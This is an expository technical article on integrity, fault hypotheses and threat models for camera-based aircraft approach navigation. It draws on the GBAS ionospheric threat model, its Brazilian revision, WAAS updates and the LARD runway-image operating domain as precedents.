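# Fault modes and threat models for vision-based approach navigation

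## How a camera guides an approach, and what integrity means

Vision-based approach navigation uses an onboard camera to work out the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Airliners already have two other aids for landing in poor visibility. The instrument landing system (ILS) guides them along radio beams from transmitters beside the runway, and satellite navigation can do the same job if a service broadcasts corrections to the raw signals. Both depend on radio signals, which interference can degrade. A camera needs neither transmitters nor satellites, so *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, proposes it as a backup for approaches on which the satellite service drops out.

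A camera used to guide an approach must do more than give a good position on most images. Whoever certifies the system needs to know how often it will be badly wrong without anyone noticing, and that rate has to be tiny. Navigation engineers call protection against such unnoticed errors *integrity*, and they developed most of its vocabulary for satellite navigation.

The example throughout is an airliner descending on a 3° slope towards a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide. It is 2 km from the threshold (the near end of the runway) and about 105 m up. The approach is Category I, so instruments guide the aircraft down to 200 feet (roughly 60 m), and the crew must then see the runway or go around.

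### From camera frame to guidance

Most of a camera frame is not runway, so a neural network has to find the part that is. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) describes a compact version in which the network returns a list of candidate runways, each with a bounding box, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the pixel positions of the four runway corners. The software keeps only the candidate with the highest score, provided that score clears a threshold.

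The corners are the *keypoints*, features whose position in the image the network predicts and whose position on the ground is already on record. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) shows how a network can locate them more finely than its grid. The system crops the frame to a small square around the runway. For each corner, the network scores every cell of a coarse grid over that square, converts the scores into probabilities, and takes the probability-weighted average position. This average can fall between pixels, and the best version was off by half a pixel on average. The network also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate, which estimates how far off the prediction may be.

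Next come the real corners. Published aeronautical data give their latitude, longitude and elevation. A geometric solver then looks for the aircraft position and attitude from which those real corners would appear where the network found them. This is the *Perspective-n-Point* problem, and in symbols the solver computes

$$\min_{\text{pose}}\ \sum_{k}\ \lVert \hat{y}_k-\pi(X_k;\text{pose})\rVert^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}$$

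where $X_k$ is the surveyed location of corner $k$, $\pi$ projects it into the image for a trial pose, $\hat{y}_k$ is the network's pixel position, and $\Sigma_k$ is the predicted uncertainty, so that doubtful corners count for less. The pose has six unknowns: three for position and three for attitude (roll, pitch and yaw).

Small pixel errors can cause large position errors at this step, and how large depends on the direction. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, simulated the example runway with a camera in which one pixel covers about 0.14 milliradians. From 2 km, moving the aircraft a metre sideways shifts the near corners by almost four pixels, while moving it a metre forward widens the near edge by less than a tenth of a pixel. Moving forward also shifts the near edge slightly down the image, but a slight change in pitch looks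 almost the same. A camera therefore measures distance along the approach least accurately. On 1,000 runway images, Theau and Ducoffe found a median position error of about 201 m when the solver used the network's corners and about 70 m even when it used the correct ones, so the network is not the only source of error.

One remedy is to take the attitude from the aircraft's inertial sensors, so that the solver only has to find the three position coordinates. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) reports that two well-placed corners are then enough. It describes a system at Airbus trained on over a million real images, taken from about 6 km out to touchdown, with up to three runways in view.

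The camera-derived position is usually combined with other sensor data before it reaches the autopilot. Klushyn and colleagues pass it, with its uncertainty, to a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights measurements by their stated precision. The filter combines it with satellite, ILS, inertial and radio-altimeter data. If the stated uncertainty for an image is too small, the filter gives that image too much weight. Thys and colleagues compute two separate solutions, one from satellites and inertial sensors and the other from the camera and inertial sensors. Their system switches to the camera solution only when the satellite service is officially out. In both designs, guidance compares the resulting position with the planned path, and the crew or autopilot corrects the difference.

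### What integrity means

Accuracy describes typical error, while integrity concerns rare, large errors and the warnings that should accompany them. According to Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in an online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, civil aviation tends to measure accuracy at the 95th percentile and integrity somewhere between the 99.999 and 99.9999999 percentiles. A system that drifts 100 m off and raises an alarm within the few seconds allowed has failed on accuracy but kept its integrity.

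The *alert limit* is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate. For Category I, *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) lists 40 m horizontally and 10 to 15 m vertically. *Integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning. Thys and colleagues allow a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one approach in five million, for the part that onboard monitoring must control.

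The software cannot measure the true position error in flight, so it computes a *protection level*, a bound on that error that holds with a stated probability under the assumed faults. The system counts as available while the protection level is below the alert limit. If the protection level rises above the limit, the system is unavailable and the crew must use something else, even though the actual error may be small. *Availability* is the fraction of time the system is usable.

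With four corners and one pixel of noise, Bruvik and colleagues computed lateral and vertical protection levels of 24 to 52 m at 2 km when the solver also had to estimate attitude. This exceeds the vertical alert limit, so the system is unavailable. When attitude was supplied from outside, the vertical protection level fell to about 6 m, which is within the limit. These calculations used a risk budget of 10⁻⁵, fifty times looser than the one above; by the same formulas, the stricter budget would make the bounds roughly a fifth larger. The bound along the approach stayed much larger, at just under 140 m. On a 3° slope, an error of that size changes the height at which the aircraft should be by 7 m, so it can't be ignored.

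*Hazardous misleading information* (HMI) is a position error beyond the alert limit that the system presents as trustworthy. In the example, the aircraft is 20 m too low, but the display shows it on the path, the protection level is 6 m and there is no alarm. Definitions vary slightly. *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) counts any error beyond the protection level as hazardous. Navipedia calls such an error misleading and reserves "hazardously misleading" for errors beyond the alert limit, as Bruvik and colleagues do.

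*Continuity* is the ability to keep working without interruption once the operation has begun. Thys and colleagues apply the requirement to the last 15 seconds of an approach that lasts about 150 seconds. Most interruptions that a fault monitor causes are false alarms. Continuity conflicts with integrity because a more sensitive monitor catches more faults but also interrupts more good approaches.

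Walter and colleagues, who helped to certify the American satellite-correction system WAAS, insist that the figure of 2 × 10⁻⁷ applies to every single approach, not just to the average. Since a single approach has only one error, they imagine a large set of approaches under essentially the same conditions and ask what share would go wrong. Engineers may average over a condition only if it is rare, random, and impossible to predict or observe. Under that rule, a night approach in haze cannot be averaged with clear noon approaches at the same airport, because anyone can see that it is night.

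### The integrity condition

Four corners supply eight pixel coordinates and the solver fits only six unknowns, which leaves some redundancy for checking whether the network has misplaced a corner. The solver finds the best-fitting pose, projects the real corners into the image from that pose, and compares them with the network's corners. The remaining mismatch is the *residual*. The monitor rejects the image when the residual exceeds a threshold. Valentin and colleagues show a case in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No pose fitted both ends, so the residual exposed the fault.

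Some faults leave no residual. If all four corners shift exactly as they would if the aircraft were 30 m to the left, the solver computes a position 30 m to the left, and the measurements fit it perfectly. Bruvik and colleagues conclude that if faults can take any form, the protection level is infinite. A finite protection level requires assumptions about which faults can occur.

Those assumptions take the form of *fault hypotheses*. Each hypothesis specifies a particular set of measurements as faulty and treats the others as nominal, meaning that their errors follow the assumed noise model. For every hypothesis, engineers multiply the probability that it is true by the probability that, if it is true, the error is beyond the limit and the monitor raises no alarm. They add up the products. The total must not exceed the risk budget minus the risk from faults that the calculation leaves out:

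$$\sum_{S} P(H_S)\;P\big(|\hat{x}_j-x_j^*|>\ell\ \text{ and }\ \lVert r\rVert<\tau\ \big|\ H_S\big)\ \le\ I_{\mathrm{REQ}}-P_{\mathrm{NM}}$$

Here $S$ is the set of faulty keypoints and $H_S$ is the hypothesis that exactly those are faulty. The sum includes $H_0$, the case with no fault, because ordinary noise alone occasionally produces a large error. The estimate along one axis, such as height, is $\hat{x}_j$, and the true value is $x_j^*$. The alert limit is $\ell$, the residual is $r$ and the monitor's threshold is $\tau$. On the right, $I_{\mathrm{REQ}}$ is the budget and $P_{\mathrm{NM}}$ is the *unmonitored risk*, the probability of faults that the calculation does not cover. It is subtracted from the budget in full, which assumes that every such fault leads to disaster. The protection level is the smallest $\ell$ for which the inequality holds.

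Thys and colleagues consider only two cases, no fault and a fault in one or more landmarks. Of the total allowed risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷, they allocate 4 × 10⁻⁸ to the first case and the remaining 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to the second. They assume that a landmark fault occurs on 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches, so the monitor may miss a dangerous fault one time in a thousand. If faults were ten times as common, it could miss only one in ten thousand. They acknowledge that the fault rate is hard to quantify, because cameras lack the decades of operating experience that satellite navigation has.

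Bruvik and colleagues treat each of the four corners as either good or faulty, which gives sixteen combinations. A pose has six unknowns and takes at least three good corners to fix, so the monitor can deal only with the four combinations in which a single corner is faulty. The eleven combinations with two or more faulty corners go into the unmonitored risk. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with probability 10⁻⁴, which puts that risk at about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This is negligible against their own budget of 10⁻⁵, but it would take up 30 per cent of a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷ before any other risk is counted.

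The 10⁻¹⁶ probability that all four corners fail together depends heavily on the assumption that they fail independently, but a network that picks the wrong runway misplaces all four at once. Bruvik and colleagues leave measuring real fault probabilities to future work.

The hypotheses must be mutually exclusive for the sum to equal the total risk. $H_{\{3\}}$ therefore means that corner 3 is wrong and the other three are good. If it allowed other corners to be wrong too, an image with corners 3 and 4 both wrong would be counted more than once. Specifying the state of every corner also makes the second factor calculable, because three good corners limit how far the fourth can pull the estimate before the residual reveals the error.

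The hypotheses must also be exhaustive, with every possible state of the measurements counted either in the sum or in the unmonitored risk. A gap is more dangerous than an overlap because it makes the risk look smaller than it is, so an incomplete sum can be mistaken for proof of safety. An overlap overstates the risk, which reduces availability to some extent.

### Fault modes, threat models and threat spaces

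A fault hypothesis specifies which measurements are bad, but not why. The causes are *fault modes*, distinct ways in which measurements depart from the nominal error model. For example, the network may mistake a taxiway edge for the runway edge, or glare may hide the far end of the runway. Such glare can corrupt the measurements of either far corner or both, so it contributes to three hypotheses. Many fault modes contribute to each hypothesis, so justifying a value for $P(H_S)$ requires knowing those modes.

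A *threat model* goes further and describes a hazardous condition by a few parameters, each with a stated bound. Walter and colleagues require it to cover the threat's nature, magnitude and likelihood. Together, the models must cover all reasonable conditions but exclude those that are unphysical or extremely improbable, since no system can guard against everything conceivable. A toy model of the misplaced far end might have two parameters, the error along the runway (up to 200 m) and its duration (up to five seconds). The *threat space* is every combination of the two within those bounds, and the system has to be safe at the worst of them. The hard part is justifying the bounds, for example by showing why the error could not be 300 m.

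"Threat" here mainly means a natural or technical hazard, rather than an attacker. Walter and colleagues' list for WAAS includes satellite clock errors, signal reflections, errors in surveyed antenna positions, and disturbances in the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that delays satellite signals. For a camera, the counterparts include fog and a dirty lens. The ionosphere is the closest precedent for what a camera system needs, because engineers managed to put bounds on its disturbances for the ground-based augmentation system (GBAS), an airport station that broadcasts satellite corrections and integrity data to landing aircraft.

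## The GBAS ionospheric threat model: how it was built, used and revised

The ionosphere begins about 50 km above the ground, where the Sun's radiation knocks electrons loose from the thin gas. These free electrons delay the timing code that a navigation satellite transmits, so a receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite. The delay grows with the number of electrons along the signal's path, which varies with time of day, season, latitude and the Sun's eleven-year activity cycle.

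A GBAS station's antennas are at surveyed points, so its software can calculate the true distance to each satellite and compare it with the measured distance. The station broadcasts the difference, and aircraft within about 45 km apply it to their own measurements to correct for the ionospheric delay. An aircraft on approach is only a few kilometres from the station, so the signals reaching both have normally crossed much the same ionosphere, and the correction removes nearly all of the delay.

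The GBAS correction fails when the ionospheric delay changes steeply between the ground station and the aircraft. Suppose the ionosphere adds 5 m to the station's measured distance to a satellite and 8 m to the aircraft's. The correction removes 5 m, which leaves the aircraft with a 3 m error and no sign that anything is wrong.

### Ordinary gradients and storm gradients

Engineers express this change as a gradient, in millimetres of delay per kilometre. *Ionospheric Threat Mitigation by Geometry Screening in Ground-Based Augmentation Systems* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2011) gives typical values of 1 to 5 mm/km. At 5 mm/km, an aircraft 6 km from the station has an uncorrected delay difference of 3 cm. The station broadcasts a standard deviation ("sigma") for the gradient, usually 4 mm/km, which the aircraft's receiver uses to compute its protection level.

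Researchers found gradients of up to 320 mm/km in data from a storm on 6 and 7 April 2000. Lee and colleagues call this a major surprise to GBAS engineers, because the broadcast sigma could not cover it. The storms of October and November 2003 were worse. On 20 November a long filament of dense ionosphere crossed the eastern United States, with an extremely sharp trailing edge over Ohio. Mirus Technology's 2014 report on Brazil, *Effects Of Southern Hemisphere Ionospheric Activity On Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)*, also reviews the American data and gives the steepest gradient that day as 413 mm/km.

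The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, defines ordinary variation as gradients of up to six times the broadcast sigma in its *GBAS safety assessment guidance related to anomalous ionospheric conditions* (2023), written for Asia and the Pacific. For a satellite directly overhead and a sigma of 4 mm/km, the limit is 24 mm/km. For lower satellites, whose signals cross the ionosphere at a slant, engineers first scale the sigma up. The limit fits the way receivers compute the fault-free protection level, which in a typical installation is 5.847 standard deviations of the position error. The protection level therefore doesn't cover gradients beyond about six sigma, and they need a separate safeguard.

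### The moving wedge

The threat model for the conterminous United States (the 48 adjoining states) treats a storm front as a wedge. Delay is low on one side of the front and high on the other, and it rises in a straight line across the zone between them. The front is straight, extends indefinitely sideways and moves at constant speed. Its bounds are:

- **Slope:** at most 375 mm/km for satellites less than 15° above the horizon, rising by 1 mm/km per degree to 425 mm/km at 65° and above.
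- **Width of the sloping zone:** 25 to 200 km.
- **Speed over the ground:** 0 to 750 m/s.
- **Total difference in delay across the front:** at most 50 m.

The total difference is the slope times the width, so the 50 m cap rules out some combinations that satisfy the other bounds. For example, the model allows a slope of 350 mm/km and a width of 200 km separately, but not together, because they would give a difference of 70 m. A front 200 km wide can have a slope of at most 250 mm/km, and a front with the maximum slope of 425 mm/km can be at most about 118 km wide.

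These numbers came from records of past storms. The ionosphere delays each frequency by a different amount, in a known ratio, so a receiver that picks up two frequencies can measure the delay. Researchers calculated the gradient between pairs of such receivers at known positions by dividing the difference in delay by the distance between them. They searched all the available storm data for the 48 contiguous states this way and set the bounds slightly above the largest gradient they could confirm.

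The 425 mm/km bound is only about 3 per cent above the steepest gradient that had been observed, 413 mm/km over Ohio. Lee and colleagues explain the margin as an allowance for measurement and estimation errors, and it makes no provision for a storm much worse than any on record. That record is short, because dense networks of receivers have existed only since about the solar peak of 2000.

The model also covers only the ionosphere. To work out a front's effect on an aircraft, engineers must add the front's direction relative to the runway, the aircraft's speed and the satellites' motion.

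### From slope to range error

For a front that the ground station fails to detect, the error in the aircraft's distance to one satellite is

$$\varepsilon = g\,(x + 2\tau v)$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $x$ is the distance between aircraft and station, $\tau$ is the time constant of a smoothing filter in the receiver and $v$ is the aircraft's speed. ICAO's worked case has the aircraft 6 km from the station as it reaches the decision height of 200 feet. With a filter constant of 100 s and a speed of 0.07 km/s (about 136 knots), the steepest front gives

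$$0.425\ \text{m/km}\times(6 + 2\times100\times0.07)\ \text{km} = 0.425\times20 = 8.5\ \text{m}$$

Only 6 of those 20 km are the distance between the aircraft and the station, and the smoothing filter accounts for the other 14. A receiver can measure distance from the timing code, which is noisy, or track changes in distance by counting cycles of the carrier wave, which is much less noisy. The filter uses the carrier to smooth the code. But the ionosphere delays the code and advances the carrier by the same amount, so when the delay changes, the two measurements diverge at twice that rate.

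When an aircraft flies at 70 m/s through a gradient of 425 mm/km, the delay changes by about 30 mm every second. Code and carrier then diverge by 60 mm/s, which produces an error of about 6 m in a filter with a 100-second time constant. The true difference in delay over 6 km adds another 2.5 m, for a total of about 8.5 m. More than two-thirds of the error therefore comes from how the receiver processes the signal, and a receiver with a shorter filter would have a smaller error in the same storm.

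The protection level allows for far less than this. Over the same 20 km, a sigma of 4 mm/km gives 8 cm for a satellite overhead, and six times that is under half a metre.

### Why the ground monitor can miss a front

The station has a monitor that detects code and carrier drifting apart. Since the station's antennas do not move, drift appears only if the delay along the line to the satellite changes with time. The delay usually changes because the satellite moves across the sky and the front moves over the ground. Engineers compare the front's velocity with that of the *pierce point*, where the line of sight crosses the ionosphere.

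If the front and the pierce point move at the same velocity, the pierce point stays at the same position relative to the front. The delay at the station then stays constant, code and carrier do not diverge, and the monitor does not detect the front. The aircraft's signal crosses a different part of the slope, so the broadcast correction is wrong for the aircraft.

Lee and colleagues distinguish three cases by the difference between the speeds of the front and the pierce point, measured at right angles to the front. For the steepest front, the full formula applies when the difference is below about 54 m/s. Between that and 110 m/s, the monitor reacts early enough to limit the range error to 4 m, and above 110 m/s it limits the error to 2.5 m. The danger is therefore limited to severe storms over an airport in which the front keeps pace with the pierce point of a satellite the aircraft is using.

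Even so, the station's software treats this case as always present. Lee and colleagues want a guarantee that does not rely on the event being rare, and a Category I station receives no outside information about whether a storm is under way. In the integrity condition, this means setting the probability of the fault hypothesis to one. Nobody then has to defend an estimate of how often such fronts occur, but the system has to be as conservative on calm days as it would be during a severe storm.

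### Screening out unsafe satellite geometries

The height error caused by an 8.5 m error in one range depends on where the satellites are. If they are well spread, the other ranges limit the effect on the computed position. In a weak arrangement, each metre of range error on a badly placed satellite might cause three metres of height error, so an 8.5 m range error would produce a height error of more than 25 m.

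The software takes the worst pair of satellites that a single front could affect and adds up their contributions:

$$E_{1,2} = |S_1\varepsilon_1| + |S_2\varepsilon_2|$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ convert range error into height error for the given satellite arrangement. The calculation includes only two satellites because a front that affects three or more is very unlikely and generally causes no more height error. With three or more, much of the error is common to all the affected ranges, and the receiver absorbs it into its clock error estimate.

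The station cannot determine exactly which satellites an aircraft is using, so it tests the full set in view and every set with one or two missing. In an example from Lee and colleagues, seven satellites give 29 possible sets. In eleven of them, the worst height error exceeded 28.78 m, the largest allowed at the decision height under obstacle clearance rules. A receiver would have rejected three of the eleven because their protection levels were already above the 10 m alert limit, but it would have accepted the other eight as safe.

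The station removes those eight by broadcasting a larger sigma than the ionosphere warrants, which raises every aircraft's protection level. It chooses the smallest increase in sigma that puts the protection level of every dangerous set above 10 m. In the example, it had to multiply sigma by 2.58, which also removed four harmless sets and left 14 of the 29 usable. This technique, called *geometry screening*, requires no change to certified receivers, and Honeywell built it into its SLS-4000 ground station. Lee and colleagues found that the station can recalculate sigma once a minute.

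Screening tolerates errors well beyond the 10 m alert limit. A set whose worst error is 25 m counts as safe because the aircraft would still clear obstacles, even though such an error would be hazardous misleading information by the strict definition. The guarantee against the worst front is that the error stays within 28.78 m.

Assuming permanent storms reduces availability, which fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent in a simulated day at Newark for an aircraft using every satellite in view. Lee and colleagues recovered the loss without loosening any bound in the threat model. The formula above allows a front to make one range too long and another too short by the same amount, but a single slope pushes both errors in the same direction, except for a brief opposite swing of less than a fifth of the final error as the smoothing filter first responds.

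The filament of November 2003 was a harder case because its two edges sloped in opposite directions. Its leading edge reached only about 120 mm/km, compared with up to 425 mm/km for the trailing edge. Lee and colleagues therefore limited an opposite error to half its full size, which they consider very conservative. In the seven-satellite example, the multiplier dropped from 2.58 to 1.47, and 23 sets remained usable. Newark returned to 100 per cent.

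### Bounds that failed in Brazil

The American bounds describe storms at middle latitudes. Near the magnetic equator the main hazard is the *plasma bubble*, a region of depleted ionosphere that forms after sunset and drifts eastwards. Electron density changes sharply on each side of the bubble. Bubbles also cause scintillation, a rapid flickering of the signal that can make a receiver lose a satellite. They can form without a major storm and are common in some seasons when the Sun is active.

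A joint Brazilian and American project examined 123 days from 2011 to 2014. Mirus Technology lists 85 days with strong scintillation, 23 with high geomagnetic activity and 7 with storms, plus 8 quiet days for reference. The team selected days by scintillation as well as by the usual magnetic indices because those indices do not fully capture disturbances at Brazil's latitudes. Software flagged possible gradients and analysts checked them by hand. The project identified 1,017 anomalous gradients, the largest of which, at 850.7 mm/km, was twice the American maximum.

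The new model has two wedges, one for each wall of the bubble. Caamano, Juan and colleagues (2025) list its bounds in *Overbounding of Near Real-Time Estimated Ionospheric Gradient Slope in Low-Latitude Regions*. The table compares these bounds with those of the American model and ICAO's model for Asia and the Pacific.

| Parameter | Conterminous US | Brazil | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum slope | 375–425 mm/km | 860 mm/km | 600 mm/km |
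| Width of sloping zone | 25–200 km | 22–454 km | not defined |
| Speed | 0–750 m/s | 40–246 m/s | not defined |
| Maximum delay difference | 50 m | 35 m | not defined |
| Time of day | any | night | not defined |

Brazil's bubbles move more slowly than American storm fronts and involve a smaller total change in delay, but the delay changes much more sharply across their edges. With a gradient of 860 mm/km, the formula gives a range error of 17.2 m for the aircraft 6 km from the station. The American bounds would have missed half of that error, and no one could have learned this from the American data. Lee and colleagues also mention a less severe model for Germany.

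Ordinary conditions also differ by region. Caamano, Juan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Ionospheric Threat Adaptation to Increase CAT-I GBAS Availability in Equatorial Regions*, use a sigma of 14 mm/km by day and 15 mm/km by night for Brazil. With these values, a gradient of 60 mm/km for a satellite overhead would be nominal in Brazil under ICAO's rule, but anomalous in Ohio.

With the larger model, geometry screening rejects so many satellite sets that Category I service in Rio de Janeiro is available only about 58.3 per cent of the time, well below the required 99 per cent. An earlier study raised availability to 89.6 per cent by giving extreme bubbles a prior probability, which related work puts at one in a thousand, instead of assuming that the worst bubble is always present. Caamano and colleagues (2026) object that some regions have too few records of extreme events to support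 such a probability, and that using one offers no protection against a future gradient larger than any in the data.

### Replacing the fixed worst case with observed gradients

Caamano and colleagues propose monitoring the ionosphere in real time with a network of receivers spread over hundreds of kilometres around the airport. Each receiver tracks how fast the ionospheric delay on each satellite's signal is changing and raises a flag when the rate passes a threshold. A plasma bubble drifting towards the airport should pass over several receivers before it arrives.

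If at least three receivers detect the same bubble, the network calculates the bubble's speed and direction from its arrival time at each receiver. It can then correct for the motion of the pierce point, which a single airport's monitor cannot do, and calculate the slope. Because underestimating the slope would be dangerous, the 2025 paper by Caamano and colleagues adds an upper bound. They allow a probability of 10⁻⁸ that the bound is too small in a way that compromises integrity, and they still assume that an anomalous gradient is certain to occur.

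The 2026 paper feeds the result into geometry screening. For each satellite, the station uses one of these slopes:

- **No disturbance detected:** the largest gradient that could be present without the network detecting it.
- **Disturbance detected and measured:** the upper bound on the measured slope.
- **Disturbance detected but not reliably measured:** the full 860 mm/km.

The station also goes back to 860 mm/km if several receivers lose the signal.

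To find the largest undetectable gradient, the researchers added 860,706 simulated bubbles to real measurements from a quiet day in 2014. They used eight existing receivers in the state of São Paulo and a hypothetical GBAS station at Guaratinguetá airport. Under cautious assumptions, the network could miss even an 860 mm/km gradient for satellites up to 35° above the horizon, so the new method offered no improvement for those satellites. Most of the missed bubbles were the slowest ones. Some of the missed bubbles affected a satellite that had only just risen, before the other receivers could track it.

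| Availability at Guaratinguetá | Fixed 860 mm/km | Network, cautious | Network, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 79.5% | 94.6% | 97.95% |
| Disturbed nights | 59.77% | 79.83% | 84.13% |

The optimistic column assumes, among other things, that if scintillation makes a nearby receiver lose a satellite, the airport's station loses it too and so cannot use a bad measurement from it. Neither version reaches 99 per cent. On the disturbed nights, bubbles affected nearly every satellite for about an hour and a half before midnight. The station then had to use the full model for all of them, and the network brought almost no benefit.

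The integrity case still needs work. One receiver is allowed to miss a dangerous gradient one time in a hundred, and six others one time in ten each. The probability that all seven miss it is 10⁻⁸ if their failures are independent, but slow relative motion can keep several receivers from detecting the same bubble. The simulation also counts a gradient as detectable if it exceeds the limit at a single receiver. Most of the receivers only have to catch nine in ten such gradients, so achieving 10⁻⁸ depends on the others responding as well. Caamano and colleagues say their simulations were not exhaustive and would have to be repeated before real use.

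Since 2016, WAAS has used a simpler form of adaptation, in which a detector switches between one table of error allowances for quiet conditions and another for disturbed ones. Sparks, Altshuler and colleagues report in *WAAS and the Ionosphere* (2026) that, on data from January 2011 to November 2013, the detector would have kept the quiet table in use more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Keeping the bounds current

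Sparks and colleagues also describe what it takes to maintain a threat model. WAAS, which serves all of North America, estimates the ionosphere from scattered measurements, and the main danger is a disturbance that falls between them. Its threat model is a table of the worst estimation errors in past storms, arranged by how sparse and how lopsided the measurements were. Real storms may not have struck at the worst possible place, so engineers delete some of the measurements from the old records and calculate how large the errors would have been without them.

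This model went through six updates between 2003 and 2023. The 2018 update added storms from the solar cycle that peaked around 2014. These storms were much weaker than the 2003 storms, yet they made the table worse, partly because WAAS had grown from 25 reference stations to 38. The new stations sampled the ionosphere in new patterns, which produced errors that the old network never had.

A more serious gap appeared off the Pacific coast of Mexico on 1 June 2013, when a deep, narrow trough in the ionosphere passed near Acapulco and only one WAAS measurement crossed it. WAAS did not use that measurement because it lay too far south, where the software's flat model of the ionosphere does not work well. The error bounds failed when engineers later tested them against data from that day and 29 June.

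Engineers fixed the problem by raising the minimum error allowance in the south from 3 m. They first tried 4.5 m in the southernmost band and 3.6 m in the next, but the test still failed. It passed with 6 m and 4.5 m. The correction entered service in May 2023, almost ten years after the trough. To find difficult days, the engineers now check how often the system's own irregularity measure was high and how far its coverage shrank, as well as magnetic indices, so they can notice a disturbance even when the indices are unremarkable.

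The May 2024 storm does not appear to have changed any of these bounds so far, though it did disrupt service. Wanner (2024) reports in *DR 158*, a US Federal Aviation Administration report, that the WAAS detector for extreme storms tripped on 10 May and the whole service area lost vertical guidance for an extended period. But the latest WAAS model that Sparks and colleagues describe, in April 2026, dates from May 2023, and the search for storm days used to build it went no further than 2018. Caamano and colleagues (2026) also keep the American slope limits for daytime and 860 mm/km for the night.

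The WAAS threat table may never include the worst hours of the May 2024 storm. Once the extreme-storm detector trips, WAAS stops providing the corrections that vertical guidance needs, so its threat model does not have to cover the conditions that follow. A Category I GBAS station has no comparable detector, so the GBAS bound would have to rise if the storm produced a gradient above 425 mm/km over the United States.

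### The method, step by step

ICAO's guidance turns this experience into a procedure. Anyone who wanted a comparable model for camera images would need an equivalent for each step.

1. **Observe.** Collect data in the region where the system will operate, from receivers typically 10 to 50 km apart. If time is short, concentrate on the evenings and nights around the equinoxes, when plasma bubbles are most common. Data from a quiet part of the solar cycle can make even the ordinary sigma too small.
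2. **Parameterise.** Describe the disturbance by a few quantities that determine the error, such as slope, width, speed and total change in delay.
3. **Bound with margin.** Go back to the events behind the extreme values and check them by hand. A receiver that briefly loses its count of carrier cycles can produce a jump that looks like a huge gradient, so ICAO wants ionosphere experts and engineers to confirm the values together. Bounds that are too low expose aircraft to unsafe conditions, and bounds that are too high reduce availability.
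4. **Find the worst undetected case.** Simulate fronts from the whole threat space against moving satellites, an approaching aircraft and the actual monitors, and record the largest error that arises before any alarm.
5. **Mitigate.** Exclude the affected satellites or enlarge the broadcast error parameters until the remaining risk fits the budget. Count false alarms too.
6. **Keep monitoring.** Review the model at least once a year. New data may reveal events outside the bounds, or show that the bounds were too cautious and can come down.

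## Defining normal conditions for a runway detector

A GBAS threat model covers variation beyond the normal range, which for the ionosphere ends at six times the broadcast sigma. To set a similar limit for a camera system, engineers have to list the conditions in which the network is meant to work, such as distance, weather and type of runway, and describe how large its errors are in those conditions. A foggy image is outside the listed conditions even if the network places every corner correctly. On a clear afternoon, the conditions may be normal, but a corner 40 pixels out of place is still outside the normal range of error.

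The list of conditions is called the *operational design domain* (ODD), a term aviation took from self-driving cars. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition used by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA): the conditions under which a machine-learning component "is specifically designed to function as intended", including limits on environment, geography and time of day.

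### The operating conditions built around LARD

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of runway images as seen from the nose of a landing aircraft. Nearly all the images are synthetic. The researchers rendered them with Google Earth Studio, which animates views of satellite imagery, and calculated where each runway corner should appear. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways.

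Normal conditions were defined before any images were generated, as a "generic landing approach cone" with six parameters. Distance and path angles are measured from the aiming point, a marking 300 m beyond the threshold.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | up to 4° either side |
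| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |

The example aircraft is 2.3 km from the aiming point. At that distance the cone extends from about 88 m to 153 m above the runway, and about 160 m to either side of the centreline. This is far wider than the 40 m horizontal alert limit, and it has to be, because a navigation aid must work when the aircraft is off the correct path in order to reveal the deviation.

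Dario and colleagues combine the cone with other restrictions from LARD to make an ODD:

- The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline and the "piano", a row of stripes at the threshold.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible, with nothing hiding any of it.
- It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other bad weather.

These conditions are stricter than they look. If two parallel runways are 300 m apart with their aiming points level, an aircraft lined up with one is also in the other's cone until it is about 4.3 km out, so it begins the approach outside the ODD and enters it on the way down. Two of the conditions conflict at the near end of the distance range, because an aircraft 150 m from the aiming point has already crossed the threshold. The near corners are then behind the camera, so the whole runway can't be visible.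 The pitch range also suits a camera tilted slightly downwards better than it suits the aircraft, since airliners normally fly a 3° approach with the nose a little above the horizon.

The daylight condition limits the system's usefulness the most. Category I guidance is mainly for approaches through cloud, which this ODD rules out. A system restricted to this ODD could back up satellite guidance only when the crew could probably see the runway from several kilometres away anyway. Dario and colleagues say they based the ODD partly on the limits of the image generator.

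They then checked 12,212 LARD training images against the cone and found only 7,868 (64 per cent) inside it. (The other 2,221 training images appear to come from five runways that LARD reserves for comparing synthetic images with real ones.) LARD does not record weather or lighting, so they could not check the daylight condition, and at most 64 per cent of the images could satisfy the full ODD.

One likely cause is that Ducoffe and colleagues generated the approaches by adding Gaussian noise to the centre of each range. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so each of the six parameters has a small chance of falling outside its range, and these chances add up. If each parameter stayed within its range 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 65 per cent of images would satisfy all six.

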